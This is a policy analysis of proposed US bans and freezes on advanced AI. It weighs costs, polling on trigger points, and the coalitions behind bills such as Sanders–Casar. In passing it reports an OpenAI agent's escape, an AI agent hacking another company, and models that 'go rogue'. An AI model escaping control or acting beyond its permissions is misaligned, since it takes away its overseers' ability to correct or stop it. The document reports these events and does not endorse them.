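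Deaths from delayed medical advances could change the answer most. About three million Americans die each year. If a one-year freeze stopped AI from preventing 1% of those deaths, 30,000 more people would die. At the official value, their lives would be worth $411 billion, more than the loss of GDP. To justify both losses, the freeze would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 1 in 6,200, or by about 1 in 1,050 if AI could have prevented 10% of the deaths. New drugs still need years of trials, so a short freeze might cause few deaths in its first year and more later. Most of the people who died because of the freeze would be old, whereas extinction would also kill every child, and the official value does not reflect that difference.

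In a 2024 model by the economist Charles Jones, people should accept very little risk of extinction for the sake of growth, even explosive growth, if extra income quickly becomes less valuable as they get richer. They should accept far more risk if AI also helps them live much longer, because they would then be weighing the risk of death against longer lives, not just higher income.

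## How much public support does an earlier trigger lose?

A freeze that costs every American $1,000 or more will last only if voters keep supporting it. Many polls find large majorities for restricting advanced AI, but most ask about one policy at a time, so they don't measure how much support an earlier ban would lose. In the poll that compares two triggers most directly, the earlier one had seven percentage points less support. Starting a real ban earlier would probably lose more, since respondents weren't told what the earlier ban would cost them. Support also seems to depend less on the trigger than on whether people can choose safety standards instead of a ban.

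### Human-level and superhuman AI

For Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the public affairs firm surveyed 2,000 US adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025. FLI published the results three days before it released its Statement on Superintelligence. Respondents read a description of *expert-level AI*, autonomous systems that "perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks". They also read one of *superhuman AI*, which would "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports how they wanted companies to treat each kind:

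| | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI | Lost by the earlier trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never develop it | 17% | 30% | 13 points |
| Develop it only once it is safe and controllable | 40% | 34% | gains 6 points |
| Total | 57% | 64% | 7 points |

The earlier trigger loses the support of about one in nine people who would hold back superhuman AI, but nearly half of those who would never allow superhuman AI. The second figure matters more for a permanent ban such as the one in the Sanders–Casar bill, because people who want proof of safety first may not want a ban at all. Some might be just as happy with a law that lets companies build whatever passes a strict test.

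Bryson Gillette surveyed another 1,000 registered voters in late September 2026. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI, which the survey defined as smarter than humans at nearly everything. That is almost twice the 30% who said "never" a year earlier. Opinion may have hardened, but the 58% probably also includes many people who would accept superintelligence once it is safe.

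In the 2025 survey, 18% of those who would hold back superhuman AI were favourable or ambivalent about expert-level AI. These are the people whose support an earlier trigger loses, and they make up about 12% of all adults. Around 5% of adults would hold back expert-level AI but not superhuman AI, a position so hard to explain that some of them were probably answering carelessly. The net difference is seven points, with a sampling error of only about two points either way because the same people judged both kinds of AI.

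The loss almost disappears among people who know most about AI. Bryson Gillette tested respondents on what AI can already do and divided them into three groups by score:

| Knowledge score | Share of sample | Would hold back expert-level AI | Would hold back superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 24% | 71% | 72% |
| Moderate | 61% | 58% | 64% |
| Low | 15% | 45% | 49% |

High scorers were also about twice as likely as low scorers to think that expert-level AI would lead to superhuman AI. Anyone who expects superhuman AI to follow soon after expert-level AI has little reason to treat them differently. If campaigners persuaded more people that the gap is short, an earlier trigger might lose less support. But high scorers are also older and better educated than average, so teaching other people the same facts might not change their minds. People who use AI every day are less supportive of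 restrictions, and 39% support unrestricted development.

The figures in this second table don't quite match the first. Weighting the three groups by size gives about 59% for expert-level AI, compared with 57% in the first table, but gives the same 64% for superhuman AI. The true loss could therefore be closer to five points than seven.

### A freeze against safety standards

The 2025 survey also asked about an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe, which is close to a freeze. Support was 64%, the same as for holding back superhuman AI. This doesn't show that a ban could start now without losing support, because 73% of the same respondents supported "slow, heavily regulated" development. The two figures add up to 137%, so at least 37% of respondents supported both stopping and continuing slowly. The survey didn't make them choose, and they were approving of caution in general.

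The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) asked people to choose between three policies. The institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026 through online panels that people volunteer to join, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. The first policy was a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. The second was mandatory standards requiring companies to prevent their most advanced models from helping to make bioweapons or evading human control. The third was no regulation, with users responsible for anything illegal they did with AI.

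Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. If everyone answered both questions, at least 42% of voters chose the ban over no regulation but not over standards. The institute also asked about banning local data centres, using the same wording for the ban each time. Support for the ban was 57% when the alternative was a data centre with no AI rules, and 38% when it was a data centre with safeguards.

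In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it, and 8% disagreed. The 61-point gap between this 82% and the 21% who chose the ban on stronger systems does not measure how much support an earlier trigger loses, because the questions differed in more than the trigger. The first asked voters to agree or disagree with a statement, and people tend to agree with statements that sound reasonable. The second offered them an attractive alternative to the ban that included a promise to keep AI under human control. A voter could agree with the first statement and choose that alternative without contradiction.

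The survey didn't compare standards with a ban on superintelligence alone, so we can't tell from it how much support starting earlier would lose. The loss would be zero if that ban also got only 21%, and almost 40 points if it got 60%.

### Slow down or stop?

Polls by news organisations and universities also find that people prefer something milder than a ban. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026) gave adults four options for what AI companies in the United States should do. 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down.

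Four of these questions describe a ban that starts at roughly the same place, the most advanced AI of the day. Support still ranges from 21% to 64%, depending on what else people could choose:

| What people judged | What else they could choose | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate pause until AI is proven safe (Bryson Gillette, 2025) | Nothing; they supported or opposed the pause | 64% |
| Ban on systems more powerful than today's (AI Policy Institute, June 2026) | No regulation | 63% |
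| Ban on systems more powerful than today's (AI Policy Institute, June 2026) | Mandatory standards | 21% |
| Stop powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated (Quinnipiac, September 2026) | Slow down, or two other options | 30% |

The polls differ in date and sample, but those differences can't explain the 42-point gap between the AI Policy Institute's two answers, because both come from the same survey. Moving the trigger from superhuman to expert-level AI changed support by only seven points in 2025. Opponents of an early ban may therefore do best by proposing strict standards instead of defending unregulated AI, and supporters would then have to explain why standards are not enough.

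The polls are less clear about whether an early trigger would lose more support from one party than the other. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults by the AP-NORC Center on 24–28 September 2026. The centre recruits its panel at random, which usually gives a better sample than volunteers do. The survey found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. This 22-point gap is much wider than in the AI Policy Institute's survey on smarter-than-human AI, where 84% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans opposed building it before companies can control it. Republicans seem almost as worried about superintelligence as Democrats are, but less keen on slowing AI down in general, so a freeze might lose more Republican support. When the institute offered standards as an alternative to a ban on stronger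 systems, 69% of Republicans and 64% of Democrats chose standards. This also suggests that a freeze would lose more Republicans, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

### The Sanders–Casar bill in a single question

The polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders–Casar bill and released the results on 9 September 2026. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that 68% supported the proposal to pause advanced AI temporarily and ban superintelligence permanently, while 25% opposed it. Support was 72% among Democrats, 70% among independents and third-party voters, and 63% among Republicans. Sanders and Casar unveiled the bill two weeks after the results came out, so voters were judging an outline.

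This is the only one of these polls about a real bill, and most Republicans said yes, which is encouraging for the sponsors. But the pause and the permanent ban have different triggers, and respondents could give only one answer for both. Suppose that 50% of voters want both parts, 25% want only the ban, 5% want only the pause and 20% want neither. If 18 of the 30 points who want only one part say yes to the combination, the poll shows 68% support. In this example, 75% of voters want the ban and only 55% want the pause, so the pause's earlier trigger loses 20 points of support that the poll doesn't reveal. With other numbers, the pause could be the more popular part.

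It is also unclear what voters took "advanced AI" to mean. Those who imagined a future system may not have realised that the pause, which starts below the level of today's leading models, would delay the next version of the chatbot on their phone. Data for Progress could test this by asking half of its sample about the permanent ban alone and the other half about the whole bill.

### Self-improving AI

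No pollster appears to have asked Americans about limiting recursive self-improvement on its own. *AI Principles* (2026) comes closest. This online survey of 1,004 likely voters, on 19 and 20 February 2026, asked them to agree or disagree with a list of principles, with a margin of error of 4.7 points. Two of them put different triggers to the same people:

| Principle | Agree | Not sure | Disagree |
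|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely, with strong public support | 69% | 24% | 9% |
| Do not design AI to self-replicate, autonomously self-improve, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction | 76% | 18% | 6% |

Here the earlier trigger gains seven points, and the share who strongly agree rises from 45% to 62%. But the second principle combines four things, including letting AI control weapons of mass destruction. Someone who has never heard of self-improvement could agree because of the weapons alone. The principle also forbids only "autonomous" self-improvement, so a voter who agreed with it might still let companies use AI in their research under supervision.

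In Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey, 59% of respondents thought that systems improving without human permission was a good reason not to develop expert-level AI, as did 69% of those with high knowledge scores. The overall figure was the lowest for any of the six risks listed, although the highest was only 64%. A limit on self-improvement probably makes sense to most voters once someone explains it, but self-improvement is not the danger that worries them most.

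A ban triggered by dangerous AI abilities might fit the public's worries better. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% of respondents were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. The first group might care more about stopping AI that helps make biological weapons than about who approves experiments inside an AI lab. Nobody has compared public support for the two triggers.

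### What changes when people hear about the cost?

Most of these polls give little evidence of what people would give up. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", but slower development is a benefit to the majority who think AI is developing too fast. A better question would mention losing something they want.

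Support for caution on AI can depend heavily on how a poll question describes competition with China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which about 80% of registered voters favoured a careful approach and 20% preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. In March 2026, the Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters whether the bigger risk was limited regulation or strict regulation that might let countries like China lead the world in AI. In that poll, 43% chose limited regulation, 33% chose strict regulation and 23% were not sure. The cautious side led by about 60 points in the first poll and 10 in the second.

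Both questions mention China, but the Fox question presents it only as a reason to hurry, and few people object to being careful. The other question presents losing to China as a possible result of the policy, so it is a better guide to support for a ban that only America adopts. In that question, 48% of Republicans and 42% of Democrats saw limited regulation as the bigger risk, which is some evidence that Republicans would not all abandon a ban once opponents brought up China.

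An economic argument might reduce support more. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC survey said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Most also said this about growing the economy, compared with about half for promoting innovation and slightly fewer for competing with China. Opponents of a freeze would therefore probably do better to emphasize jobs and prices than the AI race.

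A survey experiment can measure this kind of trade-off more precisely. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Each respondent compared pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or companies would run them, and whether they were national or international. Because these features varied independently, the researchers could estimate how much each one affected people's preferences.

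Proposals that aimed at safety were 12 points more likely to win, or about 56% to 44%, which was roughly four times the effect of either other feature. That gap is much smaller than 80% to 20%, partly because respondents were also weighing other features. The proposals concerned AI at work, in policing and in war, and none was a ban, so the experiment doesn't measure how much support an earlier trigger loses. But the results are a reason for concern about the treaty that an effective ban would probably need. Respondents in five of the countries preferred international regulation, but Americans had no clear preference and Chinese respondents preferred national regulation.

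### Who is asking?

Several of the poll sponsors want stricter rules. FLI campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and Data for Progress is a progressive firm asking about a bill by two progressives. In *New Polling*, the AI Policy Institute says its purpose is to educate the public about the urgent need for oversight to reduce catastrophic risks from superintelligence, and it has a sister organisation that campaigns for AI policy. The institute's finding that voters prefer standards to a freeze suits its aim of more oversight, though it is awkward for those who want a ban to start now.

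Quinnipiac, AP-NORC and CBS, which have no bill to promote, also find that Americans are worried about AI and want it to slow down. Sponsors have more influence over the choice of questions and the wording of the options than over the count. The 2025 survey, for example, defined expert-level AI as systems that pursue complex goals "autonomously" and run whole research projects without human guidance, which is close to what FLI's Anthony Aguirre means by AGI. In Sanders and Casar's first summary of the bill, the trigger was only AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks, which many voters might see as a useful tool. An early trigger with this milder description could lose more than seven points.

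Respondents also read in the description of superhuman AI that many researchers expect it to follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, which is the main argument for an earlier trigger. Few respondents believed the step would be so quick, but those who did may have become more willing to stop at expert-level AI. Opponents of a ban would presumably have added that progress might take much longer.

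### Support that few people vote on

Even a large majority can have little effect on politicians if few voters consider the issue a priority. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Just 2% did both (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

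An earlier trigger could lose votes this way even if most people still supported it in polls. Suppose that 57% support a ban on human-level AI and 30% oppose it, but only 3% of supporters would change their vote over the issue, compared with 15% of opponents. A politician who backed the ban would gain 1.7% of voters and lose 4.5%. Opponents might care more because an early ban would delay improvements to tools they already use. In the 2025 survey, 46% of adults used AI at least once a week. A ban at superintelligence would take away nothing that anyone uses today, so it is less likely to create opponents who vote on the issue.

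This could change quickly. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 74% of voters expected AI to become a more important political issue. Jain's poll was also taken before the OpenAI agent's escape and the whistleblowers' warnings in September. People who vote because they fear AI might still be few, but it would not take many of them to outweigh 4.5%.

### A question that would measure the loss

The polls suggest that a ban loses fairly little support, perhaps five to nine points, if it starts at autonomous human-level AI rather than at superintelligence and lasts until companies can show the AI is safe. A permanent ban starting at the same point loses about 13 points. Nobody has measured the loss for a limit on automated AI research. A freeze polls badly when the alternative is strict standards, but a ban on superintelligence might do just as badly. These estimates apply to people who have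 heard little about the economic cost.

A better survey would change one thing at a time. It could give everyone this question, with a trigger chosen at random:

> Congress is considering two plans for AI. Under Plan A, companies may build more capable AI if it passes the government's safety tests. Under Plan B, nobody may build **[trigger]** until independent scientists agree that it is safe. AI products already on sale would stay available under both plans. Which plan do you prefer?

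The possible answers would be Plan A, Plan B, neither and not sure. Half of the respondents would see only the question. The other half would also read what Plan B would delay:

| Trigger in Plan B | Cost shown to half of the respondents |
|---|---|
| AI that is far better than everyone at nearly every mental task | Plan B would probably not affect products that companies expect to sell soon |
| AI that does as well as human experts at most kinds of work | Plan B would delay AI that could do whole jobs in medicine or engineering |
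| AI that develops new AI without people approving each stage | Plan B would make new AI products improve more slowly |
| AI more capable than today's best systems | Plan B would stop better chatbots and agents from coming out until the ban ended |

Answers from the people who saw only the question would show how much support the trigger itself loses, and answers from the rest would show how much more it loses once voters know the cost. The second group should also read the best argument for Plan B, at the same length. The University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is a useful precedent. Its respondents found the argument that regulation might harm innovation persuasive, but majorities in both parties still favoured all five proposals for regulating AI.

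The survey would have to be much larger than usual. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 64% to 57%, each group needs about 760 people:

7.84 × (0.64 × 0.36 + 0.57 × 0.43) ÷ 0.07² ≈ 760

Testing four triggers in two versions each would take eight groups, or about 6,100 people in total. With a sample of 1,007, each group would have about 126 people, and the survey would probably miss any loss smaller than 17 points. Finding out whether mentioning the cost increases the loss by seven points would take roughly 12,000 people, about twice as many as the 6,100-person survey.

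The survey could then ask anyone who chose Plan B whether they would still want it if it cost them $100, $1,000 or $3,000 a year, with the amount picked at random. This would show roughly the yearly cost at which support for each trigger falls below half. A last question could ask whether they would vote against a candidate they otherwise liked who disagreed with them about the ban. A trigger that keeps the support of 57% of the public but loses most of the people who would vote that way may be harder to pass than one with fewer supporters who care more.

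## Does an earlier trigger break up the coalition?

Legislators care about who supports a ban as well as how many people do. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence drew support from scientists, religious leaders and political enemies, and campaigners who want an earlier trigger could lose some of them. The Sanders–Casar bill, which has an earlier trigger, has a much narrower group of supporters so far. But unlike the statement, the bill is also permanent, applies to one country, carries prison terms and comes from two progressives. The reasons its opponents give suggest that the early trigger explains only part of its narrower support.

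### Why such different people signed

Mowshowitz's list of the names at the top of the statement includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI; Steve Bannon, a former White House adviser to Donald Trump; and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck. Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, also signed, as did Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Prince Harry. The Center for AI Safety counts five Nobel laureates among the signers.

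Signing didn't require these people to give up anything at the time. They could all keep using the AI they had, and anyone who expected superintelligence in 30 years could expect AI products to keep improving for 30 years before the ban took effect.

They could also decide for themselves what the ban meant. Signers gave very different reasons, according to Mowshowitz, FLI's press release and Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, a podcast debate about the statement:

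| Signer | Reason or reading | Where a ban would then start |
|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell, computer scientist | It demands adequate safety measures | Wherever those measures are missing |
| Zvi Mowshowitz, blogger | Nobody should take a step with a substantial chance of directly causing superintelligence | Just before superintelligence |
| The host of Cognitive Revolution | Companies should not rush to superintelligence, especially through recursive self-improvement (RSI) | Probably at automated AI research |
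| Don Beyer, Democratic congressman | AI will fulfil its promise only if people account for the risks | Unclear |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, former OpenAI researcher | It is common sense, and the detailed policy can come later | Undecided |

Nate Soares would have written a different statement, but signed because he didn't want to quarrel over small differences. Those differences matter much more once someone has to write a law. Suppose that 40 of every 100 signers would accept a ban only at superintelligence, 35 would also accept one at automated AI research, and 25 would accept even a freeze. All 100 signed the statement, but only 60 would support a bill that starts at automated research, and only 25 would support a freeze.

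An earlier trigger could also attract people who see no point in a ban at superintelligence. Newport argues in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that Anthropic and OpenAI are not able to build it. If he is right, a ban at superintelligence would never apply to them, and the harm he expects from their attempts to build it would continue. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* goes further, claiming that "you can't ban something that doesn't exist". Many countries banned human reproductive cloning before anyone had cloned a person, so the claim is wrong as a general rule, but it does suggest that sceptics may treat a ban at superintelligence as a distraction.

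### Is the agreement worth anything?

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser and the main author of America's AI Action Plan, called the statement counterproductive and silly. He complained that it hid the cost. He also argued that only global coordination could stop someone from building superintelligence soon after it became possible, and that such coordination might give a global organisation essentially unchecked power. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser on AI, endorsed Ball's criticism and called the statement a "Stop AI" letter, even though he did not expect human-level AI any time soon.

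Someone can consistently complain that a sentence is too vague and that it would stop all AI, because a strict regulator might get to decide what the vague words mean. Signers who had a mild rule in mind would then have endorsed a severe one.

Max Tegmark, whose institute organised the statement, replied with his comparison to child labour, where the demand for a ban came before the definitions. The blogger Scott Alexander added that a vague statement can create *common knowledge*, meaning that people learn that others share their worry and that those others also know it is shared. A Republican who sees Bannon's name may find it easier to speak up, as may a Democrat who sees Rice's, and specific plans can follow. Alexander also asked why even the version Ball feared would be worse than doing nothing. Another defender pointed out that countries already ban unsafe technologies without giving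 anyone unchecked power.

Alexander is right that a movement can agree on its aim before it agrees on a law. However, we can't tell what people would give up just from knowing that they are worried. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and their companies went on building stronger models.

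FLI's call two months earlier for a six-month pause had been much more specific. Elon Musk signed that letter, but some people who were just as worried as he was did not. Yudkowsky declined because he wanted more, and Mowshowitz because he thought the letter was deeply flawed. Mowshowitz now believes the letter weakened the effect of the sentence on extinction.

The 2023 letter is some evidence that an early trigger divides people who agree about the danger, but it is weak evidence about a ban today. ChatGPT was only four months old then, and most people had never seen an AI agent, let alone one that hacked another company.

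### Who supports what?

By the end of 2026, the proposals had attracted quite different groups:

| Proposal | Where it starts | Notable supporters |
|---|---|---|
| FLI letter, March 2023 | Training anything stronger than GPT-4 | Elon Musk |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Superintelligence | Hinton, Bengio, Bannon, Beck, Rice, Prince Harry |
| Sanders–Casar bill, September 2026 | Advanced AI for the pause; superintelligence for the ban | Two leading progressives; some employees of AI companies |
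| Limits on RSI, September 2026 | AI that improves AI | The UN human rights chief and FLI; Anthropic and OpenAI have discussed slowing down |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | No trigger for stopping | Leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, 2025 | Release of advanced AI, which would need testing first | One Republican and one Democratic senator |

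These supporters agreed to different things. Signing a statement is easier than sponsoring a bill, and a company that discusses a slowdown has promised even less than a signatory.

### Why did people oppose the Sanders–Casar bill?

The bill has some support inside the industry. Cappelletti reports endorsements from Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind. Scholz, speaking for himself, thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the current path. Both men work for companies whose products the bill would delay, so endorsing it is riskier for them than signing the 2025 statement would have been.

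Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, opposes the bill, even though he told the Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency. In Marcus (2026), *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, published on the day of the announcement, he argues that a permanent, unilateral ban on all research into superhuman AI is too broad and would guarantee that the United States falls behind. He calls the proposal naive about how hard it is to compare AI with people, and fears that authoritarians could exploit the rules. He would also like more attention to harms that AI causes today.

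Marcus does not object to starting early. He says the country may need a temporary pause, perhaps lasting years. He also recommends that Sanders and Casar borrow some wording from Anthony Aguirre. Under that wording, companies could keep building narrow tools, and systems well below today's best in programming, hacking and autonomy. They could build anything with more combined intelligence, generality and autonomy only after showing an independent authority that they could control it. This rule would start at about the level of today's leading models, far earlier than the permanent ban he rejects. Marcus finds it acceptable because companies could meet the condition without waiting for Congress to repeal a law.

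Unlike Marcus, Ball objected less to a plain "never" than to FLI's conditions, which Kokotajlo had assumed were there to win over people like Ball. Mowshowitz doubts that Ball would have kept quiet about a "never". But if Marcus and Ball both mean what they say, changing how the ban ends would gain one's support and lose the other's, no matter when the ban takes effect.

The Alliance for Secure AI also refused to endorse the bill. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, told Roll Call that the sponsors "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously" but he wanted "a more measured approach". He did not say which part went too far. Three weeks earlier he had called for an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi Jinping, so he may object mainly to America acting alone, but he could equally object to the pause or the permanent ban.

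President Trump's objection is more basic. In September he told the UN General Assembly that whoever wins superintelligence wins, that America was well ahead of China and that he meant to keep it there. He also rejected what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Sanders thinks Trump mainly fears the economic effects of a slowdown. Either way, a later trigger would not win over a president who wants to build what the ban is meant to prevent. Trump also said he would call AI "superintelligence" from now on, because the word "artificial" makes it sound fake. If that usage caught on, the coalition's main term would no longer mean the same thing to everyone.

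| Opponent or holdout | Stated reasons | Would a later trigger help? |
|---|---|---|
| Marcus | Permanent, unilateral, too broad, hard to measure | Probably not; he is open to a pause |
| Alliance for Secure AI | Wants something more measured | Unclear |
| ITIF | Loses the benefits of better AI; China would continue | Partly |
| Reason | AI already in use has the banned traits | Yes |
| Donald Trump | America must win the race; opposes global control | No |

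The early trigger clearly matters to ITIF and Reason, but both favour light regulation and would probably have opposed most bans. The views of Marcus and the Alliance are better evidence because both share some of the sponsors' worries. Marcus objects to the ban being permanent and to the United States acting alone, and the Alliance has at least shown that it prefers a deal with China. Roll Call also reports Casar as saying that people in the technology industry and elsewhere dislike a mandatory American pause without an international agreement.

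The "unilateral" objection applies to the pause, because American companies would have to stop before any other country agreed to. But calling the whole bill "unilateral" is a little unfair, since it would also make the new department work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence elsewhere.

Prison terms seem to have lost the bill little support. None of these opponents gave them as a main reason, although Reason objected in its headline that the bill would "criminalize" today's AI. The effect of partisanship is harder to judge because few people would admit to opposing a bill because of who wrote it. Wu (2026), in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, reports that progressives want potential Democratic presidential candidates to make the issue a priority. This gives Republicans a reason to withhold support that is unrelated to the trigger. Most Republican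 voters liked the outline in the Data for Progress poll, so the sponsors' party may be a bigger obstacle in Congress than with the public.

Some of the early opposition may also have come from a misunderstanding. Marcus and ITIF responded on 3 September, when the summary still covered AI that could merely "match" people. Marcus's article reproduces a post claiming that all AI development in the United States would stop. Casar later denied this, and the definition of superintelligence became narrower. The final text kept the permanent ban, however, so Marcus may not have liked it any better.

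### Limits on self-improvement

Limits on RSI have some prominent supporters, which suggests that an early trigger doesn't drive people away by itself. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, called for such limits in September, two weeks before Brakel did so for FLI.

Company leaders have moved in the same direction, though not as far. In July the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each published a plan for regulating AI, according to Constantin's *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (2026). All three wanted independent testing and a body led by the United States, but they disagreed about the American government's role. On 23 September the heads of major AI firms asked the United Nations to regulate their technology, according to AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the meeting that badly managed AI could be a risk to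 all humanity. He and Sam Altman of OpenAI had also proposed on-site inspectors.

None of this commits a company to stop, and neither does the talk of a slowdown at Anthropic and OpenAI. Each company can support a slowdown without risk to itself as long as the slowdown depends on rivals joining in. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders points out that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all promised to halt or delay their work if it became too dangerous, and says that none has taken meaningful steps to keep that promise.

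"Limit RSI" is also at least as open to interpretation as "prohibit superintelligence". Türk could mean that people must approve each experiment, while a company could mean that one engineer stays involved. Most of these supporters might drop out once a bill specified one meaning. They already disagree about liability. Brakel welcomes inspectors but insists that governments must not shield AI companies from lawsuits in return.

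So an early trigger can attract a broad group as long as it stays vague. The 2025 statement may have attracted its coalition more because its wording was loose than because its trigger was late. Nobody has yet tested a precise ban that starts only at superintelligence, and such a ban might lose nearly as many signers as a precise limit on RSI.

### What did the heads of government sign?

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 22 signatories, including the German chancellor, the prime ministers of Canada, Australia and Singapore, and the presidents of Kenya and South Africa. The presidents of the United States and China and the leaders of Britain and France are not on the list. The call remained open to other leaders. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the European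 Commission, one country more than in the Finnish version.

The call asks companies to develop safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release and access for independent evaluators. It asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

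That last phrase is the closest the leaders come to a trigger. They do not say which capabilities count, how strong they must be or who would measure them, and crossing a threshold would lead only to a meeting. The text does not contain the words "superintelligence", "ban" or "pause", and a government could sign it without accepting a ban at superintelligence, RSI or any other point.

Testing would take effect long before superintelligence, since it applies to every release of a leading model. But it could miss a model that a company uses only for its own research, where self-improvement would probably happen. It is also unclear who would make testing mandatory, because the leaders address the point about testing to companies. FLI's Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, welcomed the calls at the UN for pacing and coordination, but said the urgency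 of the situation required practical solutions.

The call shows that many governments will accept some rules for today's AI, but it provides almost no evidence about whether they would halt any development. If the leaders had named a threshold and agreed to halt development there, fewer would very likely have joined.

### Republicans and milder early rules

Bannon remains the best-known Republican ally. *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground* (Barrett, 2026) reports that both men think Washington is moving too slowly to rein in AI. Both have also opposed data centres, according to Axios. But Bannon holds no office, and his agreement with Sanders that AI is dangerous does not mean he endorses the bill.

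Several Republicans in Congress have backed rules that start well before superintelligence. Josh Hawley, a senator from Missouri, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal. MacKenzie explains that developers would have to submit advanced AI, before releasing it, for tests of the risk that people use it as a weapon or lose control of it. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the two senators pressed congressional leaders in September 2026 for a vote on their AI bill.

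Companies that skipped the tests would pay $1 million a day (Reason, 2025). Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $187 million a day, so the fine would take about 0.5% of it. This is far milder than the Sanders–Casar penalties. Even so, Ball called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". A critic who dislikes government vetoes may oppose a test on today's models as firmly as a ban on superintelligence.

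Hawley's reasons also differ from FLI's. He introduced the bill partly to protect American jobs, which would need protecting even if nobody ever built superintelligence. Rules for present-day AI can therefore attract support from people who worry about work or data centres, just as a distant ban attracts people who want to keep their current tools.

Two other bipartisan bills are less restrictive. In July, Republican Nathaniel Moran and Democrat Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the government quickly order companies to turn off dangerous AI. Moran says in *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) that AI will keep advancing, "and it should". Republican Mike Lawler and Democrat Josh Gottheimer want federal standards for using AI agents safely, but Common Dreams notes that their guidelines would be voluntary.

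| Bill | When it would apply | What it would require | Republican sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Before the release of advanced AI | Testing, with a daily fine | Josh Hawley |
| AI Kill Switch Act | When AI may threaten the public | Shutdown on the government's order | Nathaniel Moran |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | When organisations use AI agents | Nothing; the guidelines are voluntary | Mike Lawler |

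All three bills could apply to AI that exists now, so Republicans do not reject early rules as such. But none of the bills would stop a company from training a stronger model. As of early December 2026, no Republican in Congress appears to have backed the Sanders–Casar bill or any other ban with an early trigger. Even Hawley's milder approach has caused trouble in his party. Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026), relaying Politico, describes his campaign as a challenge to Trump's hands-off policy. A Republican who backed an early ban would face the same conflict with Trump, and would be unlikely to avoid it by backing a ban that started at superintelligence instead.

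Sanders and Casar could test whether the early trigger drives supporters away by following Marcus's advice. They could keep the early pause, replace the permanent ban with Aguirre's condition and look for a Republican co-sponsor. If Marcus and the Alliance then endorsed the bill, the early trigger was probably not their reason for withholding support. If they still refused, the case for starting later would be stronger.

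## Can a ban begin with the endpoint and tighten later?

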